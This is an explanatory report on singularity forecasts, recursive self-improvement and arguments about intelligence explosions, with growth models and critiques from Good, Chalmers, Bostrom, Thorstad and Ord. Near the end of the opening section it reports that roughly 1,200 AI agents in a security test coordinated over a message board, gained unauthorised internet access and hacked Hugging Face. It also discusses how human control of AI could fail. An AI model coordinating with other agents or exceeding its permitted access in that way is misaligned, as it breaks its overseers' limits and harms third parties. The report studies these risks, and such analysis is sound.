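# Singularity forecasts and whether AI systems acting together could escape human control

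## What the forecasts claim, and the terms they use

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee or steer. Most versions of the forecast start from a feedback loop in which AI systems help to design better AI systems, which then help to design still better ones. Forecasters often add that such systems, thinking faster than people and acting together in large numbers, could escape human control. The idea of a singularity goes back to the 1950s. For decades it was discussed mainly by mathematicians, science-fiction writers and a small circle of futurists, but in 2026 some heads of the largest AI companies began to say that it was already under way.

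In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes him alongside his rivals. Elon Musk had been making the same argument since January. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, put the industry only in "the foothills of the singularity", and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential". Exponential growth is a weaker claim than most forecasts of a singularity, because a quantity that grows exponentially grows by the same percentage every year, and most of those forecasts require that percentage to rise.

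A more careful warning followed in September. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argued that AI systems may soon do most of the research and development (R&D) behind new AI systems, and that progress could then accelerate radically. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural-network research, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They judge that productivity gains from automated research are not yet large enough to set off an explosion. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported them as saying that self-improving models "will create" one, but they wrote "could", and Olson adds later in the article that they think it far from certain. OpenAI's chief executive had announced the singularity in the present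 tense within the previous two months or so, while the paper Pachocki signed treats an intelligence explosion, the nearest equivalent, as a possibility.

### Where the word came from, and what it means

Accounts of the singularity usually start with *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary in which Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend, the mathematician, about accelerating technological progress and the changes it brought to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The wording is Ulam's, and he does not date the conversation. The passage does not mention thinking machines.

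The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could set a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. His best-known version of the idea is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many later authors date to 1965. There he imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines.

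*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) linked the word "singularity" to machines with superhuman intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, quoted both Ulam and Good. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He thought this intelligence might come from AI, but also that computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.

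Since then the word has carried at least three meanings, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

One sense of "singularity" is accelerating change, which most readers know from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In this view, technology improves exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next, and eventually the pace transforms human life. Ulam's remark fits this sense. Such a singularity is a matter of degree, so it is easy to claim and hard to refute.

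Vinge himself used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which prediction fails, where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had already run into this limit, because their most diligent extrapolations now ended in something they could not describe. For his claim to be true, progress has to produce minds whose actions people cannot anticipate, much as animals cannot anticipate ours, but it does not have to become infinite or even keep accelerating.

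The mathematical meaning is a finite-time singularity, in which a modelled quantity grows past every limit before a fixed date. Let A stand for the capability of AI systems. If A grows in proportion to its own size, so that dA/dt = kA, the result is exponential growth, and A is finite at every date however far ahead. Now let it grow in proportion to its square, dA/dt = kA². Starting from A₀, the solution is

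A(t) = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t),

and the denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kA₀). Set A₀ to 1 and k to 1 per year, and capability doubles in the first six months, doubles again in the next three, stands at 100 times its starting value with less than four days of the year to go, and has no finite value at the end of it.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone working in the field expects a real quantity to reach a mathematical singularity. Researchers who use equations with singularities typically think that something the equation leaves out will take over before the predicted date. Physicists similarly treat singularities in their own models as signs of where a model must break down. The mathematical meaning is therefore close to Vinge's, since both mark the point where a model fails. But Vinge's models fail when the world becomes stranger than people can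 follow, while Ord's equation would most likely fail because growth had reached a limit and started to level off.

How much Altman's remark claims depends on which meaning of "singularity" he had in mind. It could be true and fairly modest if he meant accelerating change, but it would be a very large claim if he meant Vinge's horizon. Nobody can be "in" a singularity in the mathematical sense, because it is a single date on a graph, which the curve never reaches. Axios describes the singularity as "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution", which fits the feedback loop more than any of its predicted results. From here on, "singularity" alone means the period of unforeseeable or unsteerable change defined at the outset, and the mathematical case is always called by its full name.

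### Recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion

The loop is called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term, and plausibly with coining it, in writings of 2001 and 2008. They also find that people use it inconsistently, and the current literature supports this.

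Some writers apply the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to any technology that contributes to its own improvement. In that sense RSI is not new. Chan and colleagues point out that better computer chips power better tools for designing chips. Others reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Axios uses "full" RSI to mean that AI can repeatedly help to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. It reports that the industry is not there yet, because people still select the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. Olson includes speed in the definition, describing systems that improve themselves "rapidly". Ord's definition is the broadest. It includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work, cases where an AI system builds an entirely new one instead of editing itself, and cases where the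 gains quickly fade.

Ord's broad usage is the most convenient because it leaves the disputed questions open. This report uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean that AI systems contribute to the design of better AI systems, which then contribute more. RSI in this sense is already happening, but that settles very little of what is in dispute. Two newspapers can disagree about whether RSI has begun and both be right, if they define it differently.

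Two groups that cite each other's work define "intelligence explosion" in incompatible ways. Chan and colleagues mean an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Good meant something looser than either. In a note to *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever occurred in any science.

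The two recent definitions differ widely. Suppose AI progress rose to ten times its present pace and stayed there, so that three years' worth of advances arrived in under four months. Chan and colleagues would call that an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues would not, even if the speed-up were a millionfold, as long as the pace then held steady. They use the term to mean a finite-time singularity. Their definition is exact, which is useful to people who build models, but a proof that such a singularity cannot happen would not rule out the scenario in the September warning.

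From here on, this report uses the term as Chan and colleagues do. Their definition doesn't specify how many years of change must fit into how many months, and they acknowledge in a note that a precise test for an intelligence explosion is tricky and left to future work. But governments and companies would have to cope with years of change arriving in months whether or not any curve was heading for infinity.

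Cunningham and colleagues use a different term, self-sustaining acceleration, for most of their own analysis. This means that AI systems alone can keep AI progress speeding up, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power for training models. Chan and colleagues call it a necessary condition for a software-driven intelligence explosion, their main interest. Such an explosion would come from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. They concentrate on software because a company can put an improved system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction.

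Self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress is necessary for a singularity but not sufficient. If progress sped up by one per cent a year, indefinitely and with no outside help, it would still take more than two centuries to reach ten times its present pace.

### Three ways of being superintelligent

Singularity forecasts usually end with systems that surpass people, but "surpass" can mean different things. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it does best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that are beyond people in practice, just as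 much of human thinking is beyond other animals.

The guide uses an internet search to illustrate the difference between speed and numbers. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. The faster person has an advantage in serial speed, the rate at which one mind completes a chain of steps. The group has an advantage in throughput, the total work done in a given time. AI companies can increase throughput by running more copies of a system, but this doesn't increase serial speed.

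The quality of a mind's thinking is distinct from its speed. Vinge used the name "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. He doubted that a sped-up dog's mind would produce a single human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's experience. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence relied on this weak version, and that the strong version, a mind that is more than a faster human one, was the better guide to life after the singularity. Evidence that AI systems are fast or numerous is therefore not yet evidence that they can think of things people cannot.

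### The chain of claims

Writers have broken the argument into links before. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, split it into three claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would then probably follow through an intelligence explosion, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. The version that circulates in 2026 starts later, from AI systems that already do research, and it gives more weight to large numbers of systems working together. It has four steps:

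1. AI automates AI research. Systems take over a growing share of the work of designing, coding and testing their successors, and possibly all of it.
2. The loop accelerates. Better systems do more and better research, which produces better systems sooner, until years of progress fit into months.
3. The resulting systems outpace people and act together. They think faster than the people in charge of them, run in very large numbers, and adjust their actions to one another in pursuit of a result.
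4. Human control fails. People can no longer notice what the systems do, understand it, decide about it and stop or correct it in time.

Each step can hold while the next one fails. I. J. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, and Cunningham and colleagues single out that sentence as a mistake. Step 1 could happen without step 2 if each new idea is harder to find than the last, because even a fully automated laboratory could then slow down. The laboratory could also stall while waiting for something intelligence does not supply, such as chips to run experiments on.

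Acceleration might stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues consider systems that become very good at optimising AI research benchmarks without improving much at the broader tasks that matter to the economy, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could be superhuman at mathematics or computer security long before it is superhuman in general. Step 3 also combines two claims, one about throughput and one about coordination. A million copies that each do a separate job have enormous throughput but no coordination.

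Coordination among machines also need not be directed against people. Good's 1962 essay describes a future in which step 3 is true and step 4 is false. He expected intelligent machines to communicate so closely as "to act as a single machine", and presented this as a gain in efficiency over human committees, which rely on slow speech. He hoped there would eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, and worried that separate machines might come into conflict.

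The last step depends on what people can do in the meantime. Chan and colleagues expect human oversight to weaken as people withdraw from AI research and lose the expertise to spot problems. But they also say that AI could speed up safety research, and that defenders could move as fast as attackers in largely digital fields such as computer security. They are less optimistic about biology, because a virus spreads by itself while a vaccine has to be given to people one at a time.

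The later steps can also happen before the earlier ones. In July 2026, before any intelligence explosion had occurred, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents a set of computer-security tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

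## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Most later arguments for an intelligence explosion try to repair a single passage in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He needed only a definition and one long sentence. Spelled out, his argument runs:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
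2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at designing machines.
4. So it can design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine can do the same in turn, and so can each of its successors.
6. So there is an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from the first two. Step 4 needs further argument, because a machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to design a machine better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reasoned that if people designed the first machine, it is one of the machines people can design. A better designer can design a machine better than the best of those, and therefore better than itself. Good left step 5 implicit, as Ord notes, but similar reasoning applies to each successive machine.

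Step 6 does not follow from any of this. Steps 4 and 5 establish that every machine can design a better one, but not how much better, or how long the work takes. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. Every machine in this endless series designs a better one, as Good supposed, yet none is ever as much as 22 per cent better than the first. Or suppose the gains stay at 10 per cent, but the first takes one year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. After ten rounds, which take 1,023 years in total, the machines are 2.6 times as good as at the start.

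(Machines do leave human intelligence far behind in both examples, but only because Good put that into his definition of the first machine.)

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers restated the argument as three premises: there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++. He used "AI" for an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He qualified each premise with the phrase "absent defeaters", where defeaters are things like a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate effort to prevent the development. A war or a ban that stopped the research therefore wouldn't refute the argument, because it is about what intelligent systems can bring about.

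Good's gap reappears in the step from AI+ to AI++. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a detailed critique of the philosophical case, Thorstad (2024) identifies the proportionality thesis as the premise Chalmers used to close it. The thesis holds that a gain in intelligence will "always lead to proportionate increases" in skill at designing other intelligent systems. If one machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, it can design a successor that is at least another 10 per cent more intelligent, so the gains never shrink. At 10 per cent a round, machines become a hundred times as intelligent in 49 rounds and a thousand times in 73.

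The thesis concerns the size of the steps and doesn't specify how long they take. Chalmers allowed decades for each of the later stages, so someone could accept his whole argument and still reject the forecast that years of progress will soon happen in months.

Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis, as Thorstad presents it, is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. Chalmers suggested that a relatively small difference in their capacity for design made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single, favourable data point, because Turing worked when computing was new and nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. A sceptic can agree that returns were high in the 1930s and 1940s. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers shifts from talking about intelligence to talking about design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may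 well have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers.

Chalmers said his argument would work equally well with a capacity other than intelligence, so he could rewrite the example to be about design ability alone. Thorstad doesn't think this helps, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. Unlike I. J. Good's argument, Chalmers's includes a premise about the size of the steps, but that premise is worded with "always" and rests on a single case.

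Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objected that by the same induction the singularity should already exist. The objection has some merit, because people have used their abilities to extend them for thousands of years, through writing, mathematics and computers. If proportionate gains always followed, it is hard to see why the explosion did not happen before AI.

### Effort divided by difficulty

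Bostrom's version in *Superintelligence* doesn't require the steps to keep any particular size. Thorstad sets it out as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit from its current level.

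Suppose the effort a system supplies is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, dI/dt is proportional to I and growth is exponential, though perhaps slow. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, it cancels the increase in effort and growth is only linear. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, dI/dt is proportional to I², which gives a finite-time singularity.

Bostrom assumed the last of these. In his model, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures fit a system that initially supplies as much effort as its human designers, who keep working alongside it. According to Thorstad, Bostrom thought it highly likely that the rise to superintelligence would take between minutes and years.

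To explain why improvement might become easier as the system improves, Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. Thorstad accepts some of them as descriptions of what could happen. If the first human-level AI were a computer emulation of a human brain, engineers could probably make some quick improvements to it. A system could also learn from a larger body of text, such as the whole Library of Congress, or run on more or faster chips. Thorstad objects that each of these gains is one-off or limited, and Bostrom himself conceded that improvements to emulations might soon run into diminishing returns. Thorstad adds that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent.

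Bostrom also suggested that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence in a single leap, or that a system might pass some threshold of general reasoning and then apply that reasoning to itself. Thorstad thinks these suggestions just restate the hypothesis. I agree in substance, because they describe how an explosion might happen but give no reason to think that it would.

Bostrom gives a historical argument for the assumption that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. He supposes that a system had been doubling in capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) plus improvements in software, while the effort behind it stayed about constant. If constant effort produces constant percentage growth, then the effort needed for each added unit of capacity must be falling as 1/I. Thorstad replies that effort was far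 from constant. He cites an economic review by Bloom and colleagues (2020), which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry needed about eighteen times the research effort to keep up the same pace. He also denies that intelligence doubled whenever hardware did.

The point about effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. His recalcitrance is effort per unit, while the eighteenfold figure is for effort per doubling, and each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the one before. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. Eighteen times the effort therefore produced a gain three million times as large, so the effort per added transistor fell almost as steeply as Bostrom assumed. Thorstad's case against him thus depends on the other point, that intelligence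 doesn't grow as fast as transistor counts.

### Why growth might slow down

Thorstad has further objections that apply to any version of the argument. He is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects to the claim about the growth that would follow, which he considers extraordinary and in need of extraordinary evidence. The growth would have to be both fast and sustained. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

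Fast growth often doesn't last. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but in the United Nations projection he cites, it levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Under *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, one commenter replied that long-run economic growth looks hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate has risen over time, and that it isn't extraordinary to expect an old pattern to continue. But population growth followed a similar pattern, which ended. The historical record shows that growth can accelerate over long periods, which makes the claim less outlandish than Thorstad suggests, but it is little help in predicting when the acceleration will end.

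Thorstad's best-supported objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the remaining fish are harder to catch. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Replacing researchers with machines wouldn't make good ideas plentiful again, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. Thorstad allows that machines might escape one cause of the decline, which is that researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new.

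There is an important difference between drugs and AI, however. New drugs don't join the laboratory that developed them. Better AI systems can, so the supply of research labour grows along with the difficulty of the research. The same commenter pointed out that progress can therefore accelerate even though each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, provided that research output grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's examples show that difficulty rises. They can't show which of the two would win, since in none of them did the product do the research. (Economists express the contest as a single ratio, the returns to research effort.)

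*Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, assumes by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. When Kirk-Giannini posted the paper for comment, a reader objected that two copies of one system, unlike two people, don't bring different training and ideas. Kirk-Giannini replied with a thought experiment in which a machine duplicates a talented engineer called Ava. Her copies would start with identical ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones. A company that hired ordinary engineers instead would have to settle for weaker and weaker candidates as it worked through the available talent.

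The reader accepted this for a few Avas, but thought a company staffed entirely by them would be "a literal groupthink factory", with all her blind spots. Neither had data on this. Both expected the first few copies to help, and they disagreed mostly about very large numbers of them.

Bottlenecks are a different kind of obstacle. If a job takes ten hours and machines can speed up only nine of them, the job will still take at least one hour, so it can never go more than ten times faster. Thorstad expects a similar limit in AI development, because companies have to mine materials, build factories and generate power, and it isn't plausible that all of that could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

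He concludes that a single bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion, but his arithmetic shows only that it would limit the speed of progress. The limit depends on how much of the work can't be sped up. If half of it can't, progress could at most double in speed. A limit of ten times the present pace would rule out a finite-time singularity, but not an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. Which limit is more realistic depends on how AI laboratories spend their time and how much they need more chips for experiments.

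A similar question is how close the physical limits are. Thorstad explains that experts expect Moore's law to end because denser circuits need more energy and may overheat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom. These are strong reasons to think chips can't improve forever, but they are weaker objections to a software-driven intelligence explosion, which doesn't need better chips. Thorstad says only that software has limited room for improvement if today's algorithms are already close to the best possible, and he doesn't establish that they are.

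Ord agrees that there are ceilings and thinks some may be quite low. The best possible neural network might be far less intelligent than the best possible system with the same computing power, and training data might lack the information that a system would need in some fields. An explosion could then stop well before it reached physical limits. But a ceiling would prevent AI from overtaking people only if it were near the human level, and neither Ord nor Thorstad argues that it is.

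### Chess and the choice of a scale

Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources that go into it. Processing speed and memory have grown exponentially, but he argues that performance has not. He cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for underground oil. On his reading, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in each case. He also points out that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and he argues that anyone who believes this must explain what it means.

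The chess result depends on how one measures chess. Players and programs receive Elo ratings, which go up when they win and down when they lose. Ord points out that the rating is a logarithm of something more basic. In the underlying model, called the Bradley-Terry model, every player has a strength s, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Leaving draws aside, the usual Elo scale is

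rating = 400 × log₁₀(s) + a constant,

so every 400 points multiply a player's strength by ten.

A program that gains 400 points each decade makes linear progress on the Elo scale. But the same progress is exponential when measured by its odds of beating an opponent that started as its equal and has not improved. Those odds are 10 to 1 after one decade, 100 to 1 after two and 1,000 to 1 after three. Ord's criticism of papers that call progress in chess linear applies directly to Thorstad, though Ord doesn't name him in this passage.

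Ord's reply answers one part of the objection well. Thorstad asked his opponents for a measure of performance that shows consistent exponential improvement, and wrote that nobody had offered a plausible one. Playing strength in chess is such a measure, and chess is one of Thorstad's own examples. But Ord thinks it is unclear whether progress in chess is best described as linear or exponential, and his point about Elo doesn't automatically apply to weather forecasts or oil, which are measured differently.

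Part of Thorstad's objection also holds whatever scale we use to measure progress. If Elo ratings rose linearly while computing power grew exponentially, then each further 400 points required multiplying computing power by some factor, even if we attach a different number to that improvement. The extra computing power came from the chip industry, and winning at chess didn't make the programs any better at designing chess programs, so there was no feedback loop.

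Sceptics have also used the problem of scale. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Walsh argued in 2016 that growth which looks exponential on one measure of intelligence may look linear on another, and he counted this against the singularity. Ord uses much the same observation against a sceptical claim, since it is a problem for any argument that depends on the shape of a curve.

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is especially sensitive to the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose four successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on an intelligence test. Each score is twice the last, so the gains are proportionate. On a scale that uses the base-2 logarithms of those scores, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The gains are then 100, 50 and 33 per cent, so returns are diminishing. Without a reason to prefer one scale, the thesis isn't yet definite enough to be true or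 false. Bostrom's argument has the same problem, because recalcitrance is the effort needed for one "unit" of intelligence.

Ord shows that if a quantity grows past every limit by a fixed date, then so does its logarithm. Switching between the two scales therefore can't create or remove a finite-time singularity. But growth that is merely faster than exponential may look ordinary once we take logarithms.

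Even a genuine singularity in a measurement might not matter much. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. A system that goes from one error in a hundred tasks to one in a million has improved ten-thousandfold on that measure, while its success rate has risen from 99 per cent to 99.9999 per cent. If it stopped making mistakes, the average time would be infinite, but the success rate would only reach 100 per cent. Ord thinks that a widely used measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, behaves somewhat like this. METR estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before a system's success rate drops to a given level. A system with an infinite result would be perfectly reliable on that kind of task, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

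For the question of human control, we can avoid much of this by asking how systems rank and when advances happen. Whether a program beats the world's best player doesn't depend on the scale. Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion doesn't either, since it measures advances by the years they would have taken at the earlier pace. We would need to agree on which systems are ahead of which and estimate that earlier pace, but we wouldn't need to say how many times more intelligent one machine is than another.

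### A weaker thesis

In a talk in Hong Kong in December 2024, Kirk-Giannini conceded to critics that the most extreme scenarios are "highly improbable". He defended the claim that recursive self-improvement may, within a short time, change the capabilities of AI systems in ways that matter for safety (abstract in AIH Lab's *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*; speaker listed in the programme, AIH Lab's *The Linguistic and Cognitive Capacities of LLMs*, 2024).

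*Rebooting the singularity*, which Kirk-Giannini (2025) announced the following July, makes a similar argument less apologetically. He and Davidson separate a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has considerably better arguments for it, and faces much less convincing objections. They don't abandon the strong version, and in the second half of the paper they use evidence from machine learning and a new mathematical model to argue that rapid growth is also plausible.

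Thorstad's paper gives some support to the retreat. He writes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". They matter when an argument needs many rounds of improvement, because a small decline in each round compounds. The forecasts he criticises predict machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, or as far above us as we are above mice. A few years of progress compressed into several months would need far fewer rounds, and might be over before the decline had much effect.

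In the discussion under *Summary*, one reader asked why growth had to be sustained, since a few days of explosive growth might be enough. Someone defending Thorstad's position answered that a short burst would resemble the growth of world population from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader replied that the break comes when people are no longer the most intelligent agents and no longer control their own future. On that view, whether people can still correct machines when the machines pull ahead matters more than how far ahead they eventually get.

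The weaker thesis makes it harder to argue that AI would cause a catastrophe. Bostrom thought that a very fast explosion would probably let a single project dominate the world before anyone could react. Thorstad points out that if progress is slower, rival projects have time to compete and people have time to respond. If the systems are less powerful, proponents have to explain how hacking, money or persuasion could lead to a catastrophe, whereas earlier writers could appeal to almost unlimited intelligence. They also still have to show that AI research speeds up when AI does more of it. Good's argument can't establish that, because it allows every machine to be better than the last while progress slows almost to a stop.

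## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

When AI does the research, AI progress speeds up only if research labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Most of the recent work on intelligence explosions analyses this relationship by adapting a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives productivity across a whole economy.

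### A model of research

Let A be the quality of AI software. Researchers often measure it by the computing power a system needs to reach a given level of performance. If this year's systems need a third as much as last year's, A has tripled. Let E be the effective amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ,

where λ (lambda) and β (beta) are fixed numbers that describe two kinds of diminishing returns.

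The exponent λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. Jones assumed that λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.7, doubling the workforce raises the pace by only about 62 per cent.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. This is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives

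growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β.

If the workforce doesn't grow, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. When β is 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount to A every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy, one-time gains that AI researchers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

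A growing workforce can make up for this. For the growth rate to stay constant, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as E. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. If r is 2, each doubling of the workforce allows two doublings of software quality. If r is 0.5, one doubling of quality takes two doublings of the workforce.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research. If A measures how cheaply a trained system runs, doubling A lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. If A measures how cheaply a company can train a system, doubling it produces better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the effective workforce still doubles, and they admit that this is questionable. In either case E = kA for some constant k, and the equation becomes

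dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ.

The growth rate is now c · A^(λ−β), so it rises with A when λ is greater than β, meaning r is above 1. Each doubling of the workforce then produces more than one doubling of quality, and so more than one further doubling of the workforce. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as the systems improve.

Ord uses r for the exponent on A in this last equation. This report calls that exponent p to avoid confusion with its own r, so p = 1 + λ − β. Because p − 1 = β(r − 1), p is above 1 exactly when r is, but the two are equal only when r is 1 or β is 1. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 and p is 1.5.

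Ord also points out that when A measures efficiency, the model describes a "labour explosion", in which systems of fixed ability become more and more numerous, rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats this model as something of a lower bound, since automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that was more productive.

### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

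Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, because recent estimates suggest that software improvements alone halve the computing power needed for training about every 4.5 months. The second then takes about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6.

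For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add the series:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, advances that would take a year at today's pace take about five weeks.

Solving the equation exactly shows how the acceleration would look along the way. If the starting growth rate is g₀, the growth rate at time t is

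g₀ / (1 − t/t*),

where t* is the date of a finite-time singularity, about 19 months after the start in this example. The pace has only doubled when half of that time has gone. It reaches ten times its starting value with a tenth of the time left, and a hundred times with a hundredth left. After nine and a half months, software would be about six times as good as at the start, compared with about four times if progress had not accelerated at all. Given how roughly anyone can measure software quality, that might be hard to distinguish from a good year.

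A rises about 370-fold over the 17 months, an increase that would take a little over three years at today's pace. The average speed-up is therefore only slightly more than twofold, and most of the acceleration comes at the end.

If the first doubling still takes 4.5 months but λ is 0.7 and β is 1, then r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the last. The first three doublings take 17 months, the ninth alone takes almost two years, and all nine take nearly nine years. Software keeps improving and eventually passes any given level, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

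But a falling growth rate can still start very high. Chan and colleagues' example begins at today's pace, as if the automated workforce were at first no more productive than the people it replaced. Yet they also estimate that one company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while leading companies now employ thousands. Suppose that automation increased the effective workforce a hundredfold overnight, with λ still at 0.7 and β at 1. Progress would jump to about 25 times its old pace, then slow to the old pace after roughly 20 months. By then A would have doubled about 15 times, which would take nearly six years at the old pace. In this toy calculation, fading self-improvement makes more progress in its first year and a half than the accelerating version does in 17 months.

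So r settles whether progress speeds up or slows down after full automation, but not how fast it is going to begin with. (Neither calculation allows for limits on compute, data or training time.)

### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues took their values for λ and β from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), a post for the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and error). They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, and compared its growth with estimates of how fast software in that field had become more efficient.

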